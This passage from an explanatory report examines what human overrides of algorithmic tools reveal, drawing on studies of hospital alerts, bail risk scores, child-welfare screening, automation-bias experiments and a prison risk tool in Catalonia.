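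These explanations account for different parts of the pattern. The end of universal masking fits the timing, but it applied across the organisation, so it can't explain why most of the overrides came from one site. New staff and complex cases could explain the location. The alert's poor fit with nurses' work helps explain why they overrode it at all, but that problem existed before the surge. The researchers relied on timing and interviews and did not test how much each factor contributed.

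A team that has saved its inputs can replay old cases to test whether the tool has changed. If the council runs last year's claims through this year's tool and the recommendations differ, the software or its settings have changed. If the recommendations stay the same, the investigator should look for a change in the claims, the staff or the rules around the tool. Even then, the system may need redesigning. Al Wahsh and colleagues recommended sending the infection alert only to infection-control administrators, without interrupting their work.

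### What comments led two hospital systems to repair

Rubins and colleagues studied a routine version of this work at Mass General Brigham (formerly Partners) and Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Clinicians left 623,270 override comments over a period reported as 30 months, although the stated dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. Each alert also had smiling, neutral and frowning faces that opened a feedback form. Clinicians sent only 2,639 comments this way, but the researchers found a larger share of these useful for improving alerts than of the override comments.

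The researchers sorted 100 comments from each source by the problem they described. Overall, 19% reported that an alert had fired inappropriately and 14% that it had reached the wrong person, while 22% gave a clinical reason for an exception. Feedback forms supplied half the sample but fewer than one in 200 of all comments, so these shares don't describe override comments in general.

Feedback forms also reached the team faster than override comments, which came in the next day's email. Staff had temporarily set an alert about certain antidepressants to fire for every adult, to make a screenshot easier to take. Someone then moved that version into the live system by mistake. Negative feedback arrived within minutes of clinics opening, and the team fixed the fault within four hours. By then the alert had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters, compared with an average of 1.5 a day after the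 repair.

An override comment did expose another carvedilol fault. An alert warned that a patient about to have heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, and a clinician replied that the patient "already received beta blocker". The alert's drug list omitted carvedilol. After the team added it, the alert fired 97% less often.

A third repair changed what eight sepsis alerts displayed, but not how often they fired. Clinicians had complained that the alerts were firing for patients who did not have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The team concluded that the main problem was missing information, and added the risk factors, vital signs and test results that had triggered each alert. Clinicians reportedly found the revised alerts better, but that evidence is anecdotal.

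Rubins and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how many comments a team must read to find one fault. The Mass General Brigham team spends about an hour each working day reading override comments and up to another half-hour on clinical review.

### Causes and the patterns they leave

The timing and location of overrides can suggest which cause to test first.

| Cause | Pattern it tends to leave | Useful test |
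|---|---|---|
| Model | Many reviewers override the same type of case, often after an update | Run the same inputs through the previous version |
| Input data | Overrides cluster around one data source, with blanks, zeros or old dates | Correct the input and run the case again |
| Interface | Reviewers reject sound outputs or ask for the reasons behind them | Show the same cases with a different display |
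| Workflow | The override rate is high and steady, and others accept the same advice later | Change who receives the output, or when |
| Policy | Overrides change on the date of a new rule, while the software stays the same | Compare similar cases before and after that date |
| Staffing | Overrides cluster in one team or shift, or rise with workload | Give the same cases to staff elsewhere |

According to *From model failure to system harm* (2026), clinicians accept alerts less often as the alerts repeat, so overrides would rise slowly even if the alerts stayed just as accurate. The same review describes a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose false positives increased over time. An override log could look much the same in both cases. To tell them apart, it would help to have people who don't normally receive the alerts judge a sample from the first month and another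 from the latest.

Of the 68 faults that Wright and colleagues collected, 37 had been present since the alert's launch, so a control chart with a baseline from normal operation would have treated their effects as normal. In 18 cases, an alert failed to fire when it should have. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) describes one such alert, which recommended thyroid tests for patients taking the heart drug amiodarone. It stopped working after another system changed the drug's internal code. For faults like this, the number of outputs is a better clue than the override rate. Reviews of firing data uncovered 17 of the 68 faults, and reviews of override reasons uncovered five.

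### When there is no rule to read

Much of the system around a learned model is ordinary software, and faults there can still be traced by ordinary methods. In August 2025 people began to complain that Claude, a family of language models, was giving worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how the company traced the complaints to three faults in the software and servers that ran the models. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, affecting 0.8% of requests to one model at first and 16% in the worst hour.

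These were user complaints, not recorded overrides, but they show why failures in such systems are harder to reproduce. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms, so the reports seemed contradictory. With one fault, the same prompt could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

When a fault is intermittent, one successful run proves little. If it affects 5% of runs, an investigator who tries a case 20 times has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. It takes about 90 runs to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one. The investigator also needs to test the version that reviewers used. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes a bug in the company's programming assistant that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. An unrelated change to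 the display hid the bug in most of the company's test sessions, and engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Investigators can also remove parts of a system one at a time. Anthropic did this with individual lines of the assistant's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request. It found that an instruction to keep answers short had reduced performance by 3% on one evaluation. The instruction had passed several weeks of testing on a narrower set of evaluations.

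Input faults are harder to identify when real conditions may also have changed. Suppose the rent tool suddenly receives many more claims with an income of zero. Local employers may have cut jobs, or the payroll feed may have failed and filled the gaps with zeros. The two explanations look the same in the income data but need different responses. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes simulating each one on older cases with known outcomes. The council would imitate a failed feed by setting income to zero in some old claims and keeping their correct decisions. It would imitate job losses by giving more weight to old claims from people who really had no income. It could then measure how the two changes affect the tool's accuracy, separately and together. The council would still need evidence from the feed itself, such as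 a log of failed transfers, to know which change had occurred.

The most visible data fault may not be the one to repair first. Leest and colleagues added five faults to data from a music streaming service, where a model predicted which customers would cancel. In one week, customer profiles failed to load for a large share of cases, but fixing this would have improved the predictions very little. Correcting a mix-up in payment codes would have helped most. In another week, updating stale activity data lowered one measure of the model's performance. The researchers knew what the faults were because they had created them, so their method may work less well in a real incident.

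If the inputs and surrounding software are sound, investigators can narrow down where the model fails. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents SHIFT, a statistical method that tests whether any sufficiently large group has suffered a serious loss of performance. It checks separately for losses due to a change in the mix of cases and losses due to a change in how the cases' features relate to outcomes. If it finds a loss, it tests which variables could explain it. SHIFT keeps every explanation that the data cannot rule out, so a small dataset may leave many, and a human expert must decide which is the real cause. The method also needs the correct outcome for each case, and a reviewer's override is only a substitute for that.

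Changing one detail of a case while holding the rest fixed can provide more direct evidence. The council could take 200 claims from employed applicants and change only the job type to self-employed, leaving income and everything else the same. If 30 recommendations switch from approval to refusal, and no eligibility rule justifies the difference, the council has found a failure mode. It can warn caseworkers or stop using the tool for self-employed applicants without knowing which part of the model is responsible. If the provider retrains the model, the council should repeat the test on those 200 claims and on a broad sample of others, in case retraining has created new errors.

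## When the reviewer who overrides is wrong

If an investigator examines a cluster of overrides and finds no fault in the model, the data, the screen or the rules, the remaining possibility is that the reviewers were wrong. Researchers have measured how often reviewers are wrong to override in hospitals, courts and child-welfare services, with very different results.

### Overrides of medication alerts

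In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged appropriate depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Range in the review's summary | Range in the individual studies |
|---|---:|---:|
| Duplicate drug | Not given | 82–98% |
| Allergy | 63–100% | 83–100% |
| Dose | 44–89% | 44–89% |
| Drug interaction | 0–95% | 0–84% |
| Kidney function | 27–88% | 12–88% |
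| Older patients | 14–57% | 14–57% |

The two columns disagree for three alert types, apparently because of mistakes in the summary. The summary's lowest figure for allergy alerts and its highest for drug interaction alerts match override rates listed elsewhere in the review, and its range for kidney alerts leaves out a study that found 12%.

Prescribers' reasons help explain the differences. They often overrode an allergy alert because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction, and a duplicate-drug alert because the patient needed two strengths of the same drug. An alert about kidney function is probably harder to dismiss, since it is usually based on a blood test. But the type of alert explains only part of the variation, because in three studies in intensive care units, 0%, 82% and 84% of overrides of drug interaction alerts were judged appropriate.

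Pharmacists made most of these judgments, sometimes with physicians and in one study also with a nurse. The reviewers agreed closely, with kappas from 0.79 to 0.97, but their criteria could count an override as appropriate if the prescriber gave an acceptable reason, such as "will monitor as recommended". An override could therefore be judged appropriate even when the alert was right, so the share of overrides that point to a faulty alert is probably lower than the share judged appropriate. All five studies that looked at harm linked inappropriate overrides to more adverse drug effects.

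The Seoul study by Park and colleagues is a better test of what an override shows about an alert, because its panel also judged alerts that the log did not list as overridden. The panel judged 14 of the 200 alerts logged as overridden to be clinically relevant (7.0%), and 14 of the other 182 (7.7%). An override in that log was almost no evidence of whether an alert was clinically relevant, partly because the log missed re-entered orders.

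Results for the same type of alert also differ between hospitals. Alsaidan and colleagues found poor overrides of allergy alerts in Riyadh, the reverse of the pattern in the earlier studies. *The Overriding of Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Drug Safety Alerts* examined 11,350 overridden alerts at a hospital in Jeddah, where staff were most likely to respond appropriately to allergy alerts and did worse with dose alerts. A hospital has to check a sample of its own overrides to know how far to trust them.

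### Judges who override a risk score

Bail decisions allow a stricter test because the court later learns whether the defendants it released missed a court date or were arrested again. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a large mid-Atlantic US city where judges see a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of those two outcomes.

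Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair to lenient judges. A judge who releases more people will usually release riskier ones, even if she ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the comparison is with the 80% whom the algorithm scores as least risky:

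$$\Delta_j = M_j - M_{s(j)}$$

Here *M*ⱼ is the misconduct rate among the people judge *j* releases, and *M*ₛ₍ⱼ₎ is what the rate would be if the algorithm chose the same number of people to release. The difference is zero for a judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more or fewer people. A positive difference means that her disagreements with the algorithm's ranking make decisions less accurate.

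Nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done, so the second rate is an estimate. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, and some judges released nearly everyone with a low score. The researchers used the pattern across judges to estimate what would have happened if judges had released every defendant below a given score.

The 2023 working paper covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain, which came to 18% of all recommendations. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than a random choice of whom to release. The 69% figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points.

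The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the judges had released everyone, an estimated 14.7% would have committed misconduct. By these estimates, the people they detained were less risky on average than the people they released.

The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only violent crime, and when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. These checks address the objection that the judges had a goal the study did not measure, such as preventing violent crime even if more defendants missed court dates. In every group of defendants the study examined, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm. These findings describe each judge's overrides as a whole, so a judge with a poor average may still have been right in many individual cases.

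### What the better judges did differently

The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, and this was not just luck, since judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Override rate, experience, politics and a law degree did not predict which judges would beat the algorithm, but former police officers were less likely to do so.

This makes it hard to judge reviewers by how often they override. The relationship between override rate and decision quality can also differ between settings. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), whose work Angelova and colleagues discuss, found that hiring managers with high override rates made worse hires.

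To find out what set the better judges apart, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. The predicted decisions for the two groups led to almost the same misconduct rates. The better judges' actual decisions were more accurate than those predictions, and the worse judges' were less accurate. The two groups probably differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked.

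Some of that information was in the report the judge had. The worse judges were less likely to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They gave too little weight to warnings from pretrial staff, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less on race.

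The worse judges also reacted to events that had nothing to do with the defendant. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, these judges' release rate in other cases fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate barely changed. In an override log, this would look like a sudden run of disagreements with the algorithm, and an analyst might wrongly suspect a software update.

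### Evidence in favour of reviewers

The results of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgement. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,891 first arrests in which the court randomly decided whether the judge would see a tool's recommendation on cash bail. Without the recommendation, judges decided differently from the tool in just over 30% of cases. Seeing it reduced disagreement by about 5.6 percentage points but did not make their decisions significantly more accurate.

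If the court had followed the tool every time, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have been arrested again. The judges' decisions were clearly preferable to the tool's recommendations if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested again. Below that ratio, it was unclear from the data which were better. These interim results cover about 40% of the cases in the trial.

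The two bail studies can both be right, because they make different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they tested how well judges and the algorithm rank defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations as they stood, including the cut-off for how much risk to tolerate. A tool can rank people well and still recommend bail too often. In that case, overrides are evidence that the cut-off is too strict, even if judges would rank defendants less accurately than the tool. The analysis of overrides in the Wisconsin trial found no clear improvement in accuracy, so the trial did not show that judges were good at choosing which recommendations to override.

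*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) offers rare evidence about overrides when a tool was malfunctioning. The study examined a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which calls to investigate with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or above, it labelled the call a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it. For part of the period from August 2016 to December 2017, database queries wrongly returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

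Workers overrode the mandatory label, by not investigating, on 34% of all calls that had it and 43% of those that should not have had it. The difference is real, but an analyst with only the override log would have had trouble finding the fault from that difference.

Workers did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose corrected score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. After investigation, the county offered services to more than half of the families in the first group and 15% in the second. A social worker made the decision on services after visiting the family, so it provided a check separate from the model's corrected score, which the researchers had otherwise treated as the right answer.

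The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. This doesn't show that they knew a score was wrong, because a worker who ignored the score and read the file would have left the same pattern. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying the tool's inputs might have exposed the fault, but it might also have discouraged workers from checking the original records.

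Reviewers' advantage may shrink as AI improves. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They cite an analysis of 106 experiments in which adding a person improved results when people were better than the AI at the task, and worsened them when the AI was better. Most of their evidence about medicine comes from simulated cases, and two of the four authors have financial interests in medical AI. If the pattern holds in clinics, the same doctors' overrides will become less reliable evidence of AI failures as the AI improves.

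### When overrides become training data

An organisation can check a doubtful override before changing anything. The risk is greater when a system is retrained with overrides as labels, because it can learn its reviewers' mistakes.

Singh and colleagues give override rates for their hypothetical example of the heart failure drug that less experienced clinicians avoid prescribing. Experienced internists override the recommendation 15% of the time, mid-career nurse practitioners 55% and early-career nurse practitioners 80%. The overall rate is 55%, so a system that weights every override equally would drop the recommendation, which Singh and colleagues call suppression bias. The internists' much lower rate suggests that the drug is usually the right choice and that other staff need help prescribing it.

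Their solution is to give more weight to skilled clinicians. The model estimates the chance that a clinician will prefer an alternative *a′* to the recommendation *r* as

$$P(a' \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta(\kappa)\,[R(a') - R(r)]\big), \qquad \beta(\kappa) = \beta_0 + \beta_1\kappa$$

*R* is the value of an action for this patient under the clinic's payment contract. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. κ is the clinician's skill score, from 0 to 1. When κ is high, β is large, and the clinician is very likely to choose the better action even if the difference in value is small. The model learns less from the choices of a clinician with low κ because they are closer to random.

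Suppose 35 of 50 clinicians override the recommendation and have a skill of 0.2, while the other 15 accept it and have a skill of 0.9. Let β₀ be 0.2 and β₁ be 1. In training, β appears in the formula and again as a weight on each decision, so the number of clinicians times β² determines which action the model ends up preferring:

| | Clinicians | Skill κ | β | Clinicians × β² |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
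| Override | 35 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Accept | 15 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 18.2 |

Although the overrides would outweigh the acceptances by 35 to 15 if all weights were equal, the acceptances come out ahead with these weights, and the system keeps the recommendation. But the result depends on β₀ and β₁, and Singh and colleagues give no values for them. If β₀ were 1 and β₁ were 0.5, the overrides would outweigh the acceptances by 42 to 32.

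The formula also does not fit the example that motivates it. If the recommendation is the better action, the formula gives every clinician, however unskilled, less than a 50% chance of overriding it, so it cannot produce the 80% override rate among early-career nurse practitioners. The formula treats low skill as randomness, but these nurse practitioners consistently avoid a drug they have never started alone. A better model would need a separate term for actions that a clinician tends to avoid.

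### Who decides which clinicians are skilled

The system has to estimate κ from the same decisions it learns from, so it alternates between two steps. First, it holds its values for each action fixed and rates clinicians as skilled if those values predict their choices well. Then it holds the skill ratings fixed and updates the values, giving more weight to the clinicians it rated highly. Clinicians therefore gain influence over the system by agreeing with it and lose influence by disagreeing, even when they have good reasons to disagree. The system could end up learning a habit that the clinicians share but that doesn't help patients.

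Singh and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes in cases kept out of training. If the actions it rates higher are associated with worse outcomes, developers would reject the model and start again with stronger initial assumptions about who is skilled.

This check depends on good evidence about what caused the outcomes. Doctors may refer their sickest patients to a cardiologist, and those patients may end up in hospital whatever treatment they get. A simple comparison would make the referral look harmful. Some outcomes also never reach the system, for example when a patient changes insurer or slowly becomes less able to manage at home. Singh and colleagues say that statistical methods are needed to separate cause from coincidence, but they do not develop them.

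Weighting overrides by skill can make matters worse if the most skilled clinicians trained in the same place and share an outdated habit, because the system will adopt that habit faster than it would with equal weights. The proposal grew out of work in a live clinical service, but its authors had yet to publish tests of its predictions.

### Mistakes that leave no overrides

Retraining can also stop the system from making a sound recommendation. The override log will then contain no evidence of the mistake, as with the beta blocker alerts that failed to fire.

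Singh and colleagues give the example of an organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer fewer patients to cardiologists. The clinicians override recommendations to refer, and the system learns to recommend fewer referrals. Some patients who need a cardiologist then get no referral, and when they become seriously ill, the records show only that their condition worsened. While the system fails these patients, all the usual measures improve: the override rate falls, the model's predictions match clinicians' choices, and the skill estimates stabilise.

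The danger is greatest for alerts and other systems that don't produce an output for every case. The council's rent tool must recommend approval or refusal for every claim, so if retraining makes it refuse too many people, caseworkers can still override the refusals.

Singh and colleagues recommend tracking what the system has stopped recommending, comparing its advice with clinical guidelines, and occasionally showing recommendations that it now ranks low. For example, a clinic with 1,000 eligible patients a month could show a dropped recommendation for a random 5% of them. The clinic would then get about 50 new decisions a month, enough to notice if skilled clinicians usually accept the recommendation. It would need to keep these cases separate from ordinary ones, since a clinician who has not seen the recommendation for a year may reject it because it is unfamiliar.

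### Deciding which overrides to believe

Before anyone repairs or retrains a system because of a group of overrides, they should look for evidence that doesn't depend on the reviewers who made those overrides. Later outcomes are the most direct evidence where they exist. If caseworkers approved 140 claims that the rent tool recommended refusing, the council can check how many later turned out to be ineligible. It has less evidence when caseworkers refused claims that the tool recommended approving, because a refusal prevents the outcome that would test it. Comparisons should also hold the overall approval rate fixed, as the first bail study did, so that a lenient caseworker isn't mistaken for an inaccurate one.

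A blind second opinion can help when outcomes are missing or slow to arrive. An expert decides a mix of overridden and accepted cases from the saved inputs, without seeing the tool's output or the reviewer's decision. If experts disagree with the tool in 30 of 50 overridden cases and 5 of 50 accepted ones, the overrides contain information about the tool's errors. If the counts are 6 and 5, the overrides contain almost none, as in Seoul. Two experts should judge each case, because the comparison means little if they often disagree with each other.

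Agreement among skilled reviewers is useful only if the organisation measures skill independently, for instance by scoring earlier decisions against known outcomes, and compares reviewers on similar cases. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break down some of these drugs slowly. Emergency staff overrode 4% of the alerts and rheumatologists 57%, which resembles the gap between internists and nurse practitioners in the hypothetical example. But clinicians overrode 60% of alerts for patients who had taken such painkillers before, and only 4% for everyone else. The gap between specialties may exist because rheumatologists saw more patients who had already used the drugs. Giving both groups the same cases would separate the effect of the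 specialty from the effect of the patients.

Incentives can change reviewers' overrides even when the tool and the cases stay the same. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a competitive election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. Payment can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues point out that a clinic paid per visit has a financial reason to prefer a referral to a prescription.

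A recommendation can change how much blame a reviewer risks for a decision. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, perhaps because a judge who follows it has less to fear if the defendant commits a crime. By the same logic, an override that exposes the reviewer to blame is better evidence that the tool was wrong than one that protects them. If the council disciplines caseworkers for overpayments but never for wrongful refusals, it should be quicker to believe a caseworker who approves a claim against the tool's advice than one who refuses it.

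## When the AI is wrong and nobody overrides it

Checking overrides, however carefully, reveals nothing about the wrong outputs that reviewers accepted, so a low override rate can hide a failing system.

Suppose an update to the council's rent tool raises its error rate from 8% to 16%. Meanwhile, caseworkers have come to trust the tool and have more claims to get through, so they now override 20% of wrong recommendations instead of 50%, and 2% of correct ones instead of 4%.

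| Per 10,000 recommendations | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong recommendations | 800 | 1,600 |
| Wrong and overridden | 400 | 320 |
| Wrong and accepted (missed errors) | 400 | 1,280 |
| Correct but overridden | 368 | 168 |
| All overrides | 768 | 488 |
| Override rate | 7.7% | 4.9% |

The override rate falls by more than a third while missed errors more than triple. A manager who assumed that caseworkers were as alert as before would infer from the new rate that only 1.9% of recommendations were wrong. Checking the overrides would not reveal the mistake, because the share that point to a real error rises from 52% to 66%. On the control chart for 1,000 recommendations a week, the rate would fall below the lower limit in about two weeks out of three, but an improvement in the tool could also cause this.

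In signal detection terms, the caseworkers' ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (*d′*) has fallen from 1.75 to 1.21, and their reluctance to override (*c*) has risen from 0.88 to 1.45. These numbers are invented, but researchers have run several experiments on how people respond when an AI gives them wrong answers.

### Experiments on automation bias

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, users of automated systems sometimes overlook problems the system fails to flag, and sometimes act on its incorrect advice. Neither mistake produces an override.

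In one experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The AI was simulated and made far more mistakes than a hospital would tolerate, so these figures don't show how often radiologists miss an AI's errors at work.

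In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) studied whether physicians would notice an AI getting worse. The 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The instructions described the AI as 96% accurate, but the researchers had edited its answers so that 90% were correct in the first ten cases, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

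The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. While the AI was reliable, they did worse than the AI alone. Once it deteriorated, they did better than the AI but worse than physicians working without it.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own. The others had to answer first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Answering first brought no clear benefit, although designers often propose it because someone who has already formed a view should find it easier to question the AI. In the last ten cases, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 24 people in each group, the true difference in those cases could be anywhere from slightly in favor of answering first to about 27 points in favor of seeing the AI's answer first.

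The accuracy of that group's first answers stayed about the same throughout the study, so the physicians must have abandoned some correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their first answers fell anyway, and sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians doubted themselves because they believed the AI was 96% accurate. An ordinary override log would record these changes of mind as acceptances. If the log also kept the first answer, an investigator could find the cases where a reviewer had disagreed with the AI and then switched to its answer.

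After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 (37.5%) said so when asked directly whether it had changed. Yet the rate at which they overrode it had at least doubled. Their accuracy in the first ten cases implies an override rate of between 9% and 29%. In the last ten, every AI answer was wrong, so their 58% accuracy means that they overrode 58% of the answers. A chart of everyone's decisions could have revealed a failure that most of the physicians didn't notice.

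A real failure would probably be harder to find in one respect, because few systems go from 90% accuracy to zero within 40 cases. But doctors in a clinic can examine the patient, look at other tests and ask a colleague, although they are busier and may have used the system successfully for months. In the study, the cases with the worst AI answers always came last, so the order may have affected the results. The study also can't separate the effect of the AI's errors in the last ten cases from the effect of the mismatched pictures.

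Doctors see what happens to some of their patients, which might alert them to a faulty AI system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments that tested this, with 105 and 118 people who said they were physicians. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half less sensitive. The participant decided whether to give each patient the drug, then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well for both groups in the first experiment and for neither group in the second.

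| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| Share given the drug: "highly sensitive" | 89% | 78% |
| Share given the drug: "less sensitive" | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness: "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness: "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

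In the first experiment, the physicians' decisions may have made the labels look right. They gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65% of that group recovered, compared with 48% of the others. Anyone who compared the two recovery rates without separating treated from untreated patients would have concluded that the labels worked. The council could make the same mistake if a tool labelled some applicants as likely to be overpaid and caseworkers checked those applicants more often. The caseworkers would find more overpayments in that group even if the labels were random.

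This can't explain the second experiment, in which 70% of patients recovered whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated the useless drug as moderately effective, and rated it higher for patients labelled highly sensitive. Opinions about AI don't seem to explain the results either. In the first experiment, neither the participants' general attitude to AI nor their view of this system's reliability significantly affected whom they treated.

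Vinas and colleagues measured treatment decisions and beliefs, which are not exactly overrides. The AI labelled patients but made no recommendations, so a physician could give the drug to a "less sensitive" patient without rejecting the label. No comparison group received the same labels from another source, so the experiments don't show that labels have more influence when they come from an AI. Members of the public behaved similarly in an earlier version that didn't attribute the labels to an AI. Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the label may be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease or the patient, which is rarely true in practice.

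In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases and 75 minutes to diagnose them. The physicians had already had 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half of them the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

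Physicians who received ChatGPT recommendations containing errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the benefit of ChatGPT's good advice outweighs the harm of its bad advice. It also doesn't show how often such errors arise in practice, because the researchers chose their number and content.

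*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a second trial, which tested a possible remedy on 72 physicians, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on the average rating from three different language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can help only when the rating models detect the error, and they may detect mistakes planted by a researcher much better than misconceptions they all share.

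People sometimes trust machines too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US public with a sample from the US Military Academy at West Point. The public sample followed incorrect AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and discounted correct advice at a rate of 45.1%. The West Point rates were 3.9% and 44.4%. If reviewers behaved like this, many of the overrides in a log would be of correct advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. The council therefore can't take its detection rate from any of these experiments.

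### Low override rates in public services

Prisons in Catalonia, a region of Spain, use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend, be violent in prison, self-harm or break the terms of a temporary release. Staff interview each inmate about every six months and enter their findings, and the software rates the risk as low, medium or high. About 100 staff validators then decide whether the rating is right. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said that the validators' decision matched the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more", which would mean they override at most 5% of its results.

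The validators may agree so often because the tool is accurate, but the published evidence gives this only limited support. According to a 2014 report, 77% of the inmates who reoffended had a medium or high risk rating, and 57% of those who did not reoffend had a low one. About 82% of the inmates with a medium or high rating did not reoffend. Together, these figures imply that the rating did not match the outcome for about four inmates in ten. A mismatch doesn't prove that a rating was wrong, and the figures come from an early version of the tool.

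Validators might not do any better without the tool. Carlos Castillo, a researcher who has studied it, writes for ICREA, a Catalan research institution, that it is about as accurate as human experts and tends to be more lenient. Equal accuracy could be a good reason to accept the tool's ratings, but it wouldn't produce 95% agreement. Experts who judged the same inmates independently, and less leniently, would probably disagree with the tool in more than 5% of cases.

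The Eticas Foundation, which has examined RisCanvi from outside the prison service, says staff "seem to simply accept by default". A high rate of agreement isn't enough to show this. Some disagreements may also never reach the validator, because a psychologist who thinks an inmate is dangerous can score the risk factors more severely.

Staff can have a low opinion of a tool they are expected to use. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles. HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018) explains that the profile determined the kind of help each person could receive. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that 44% of job centres called the profiling useless and 80% wanted it changed. If a clerk accepts the output of a tool they consider useless, that is little evidence that the output was right.

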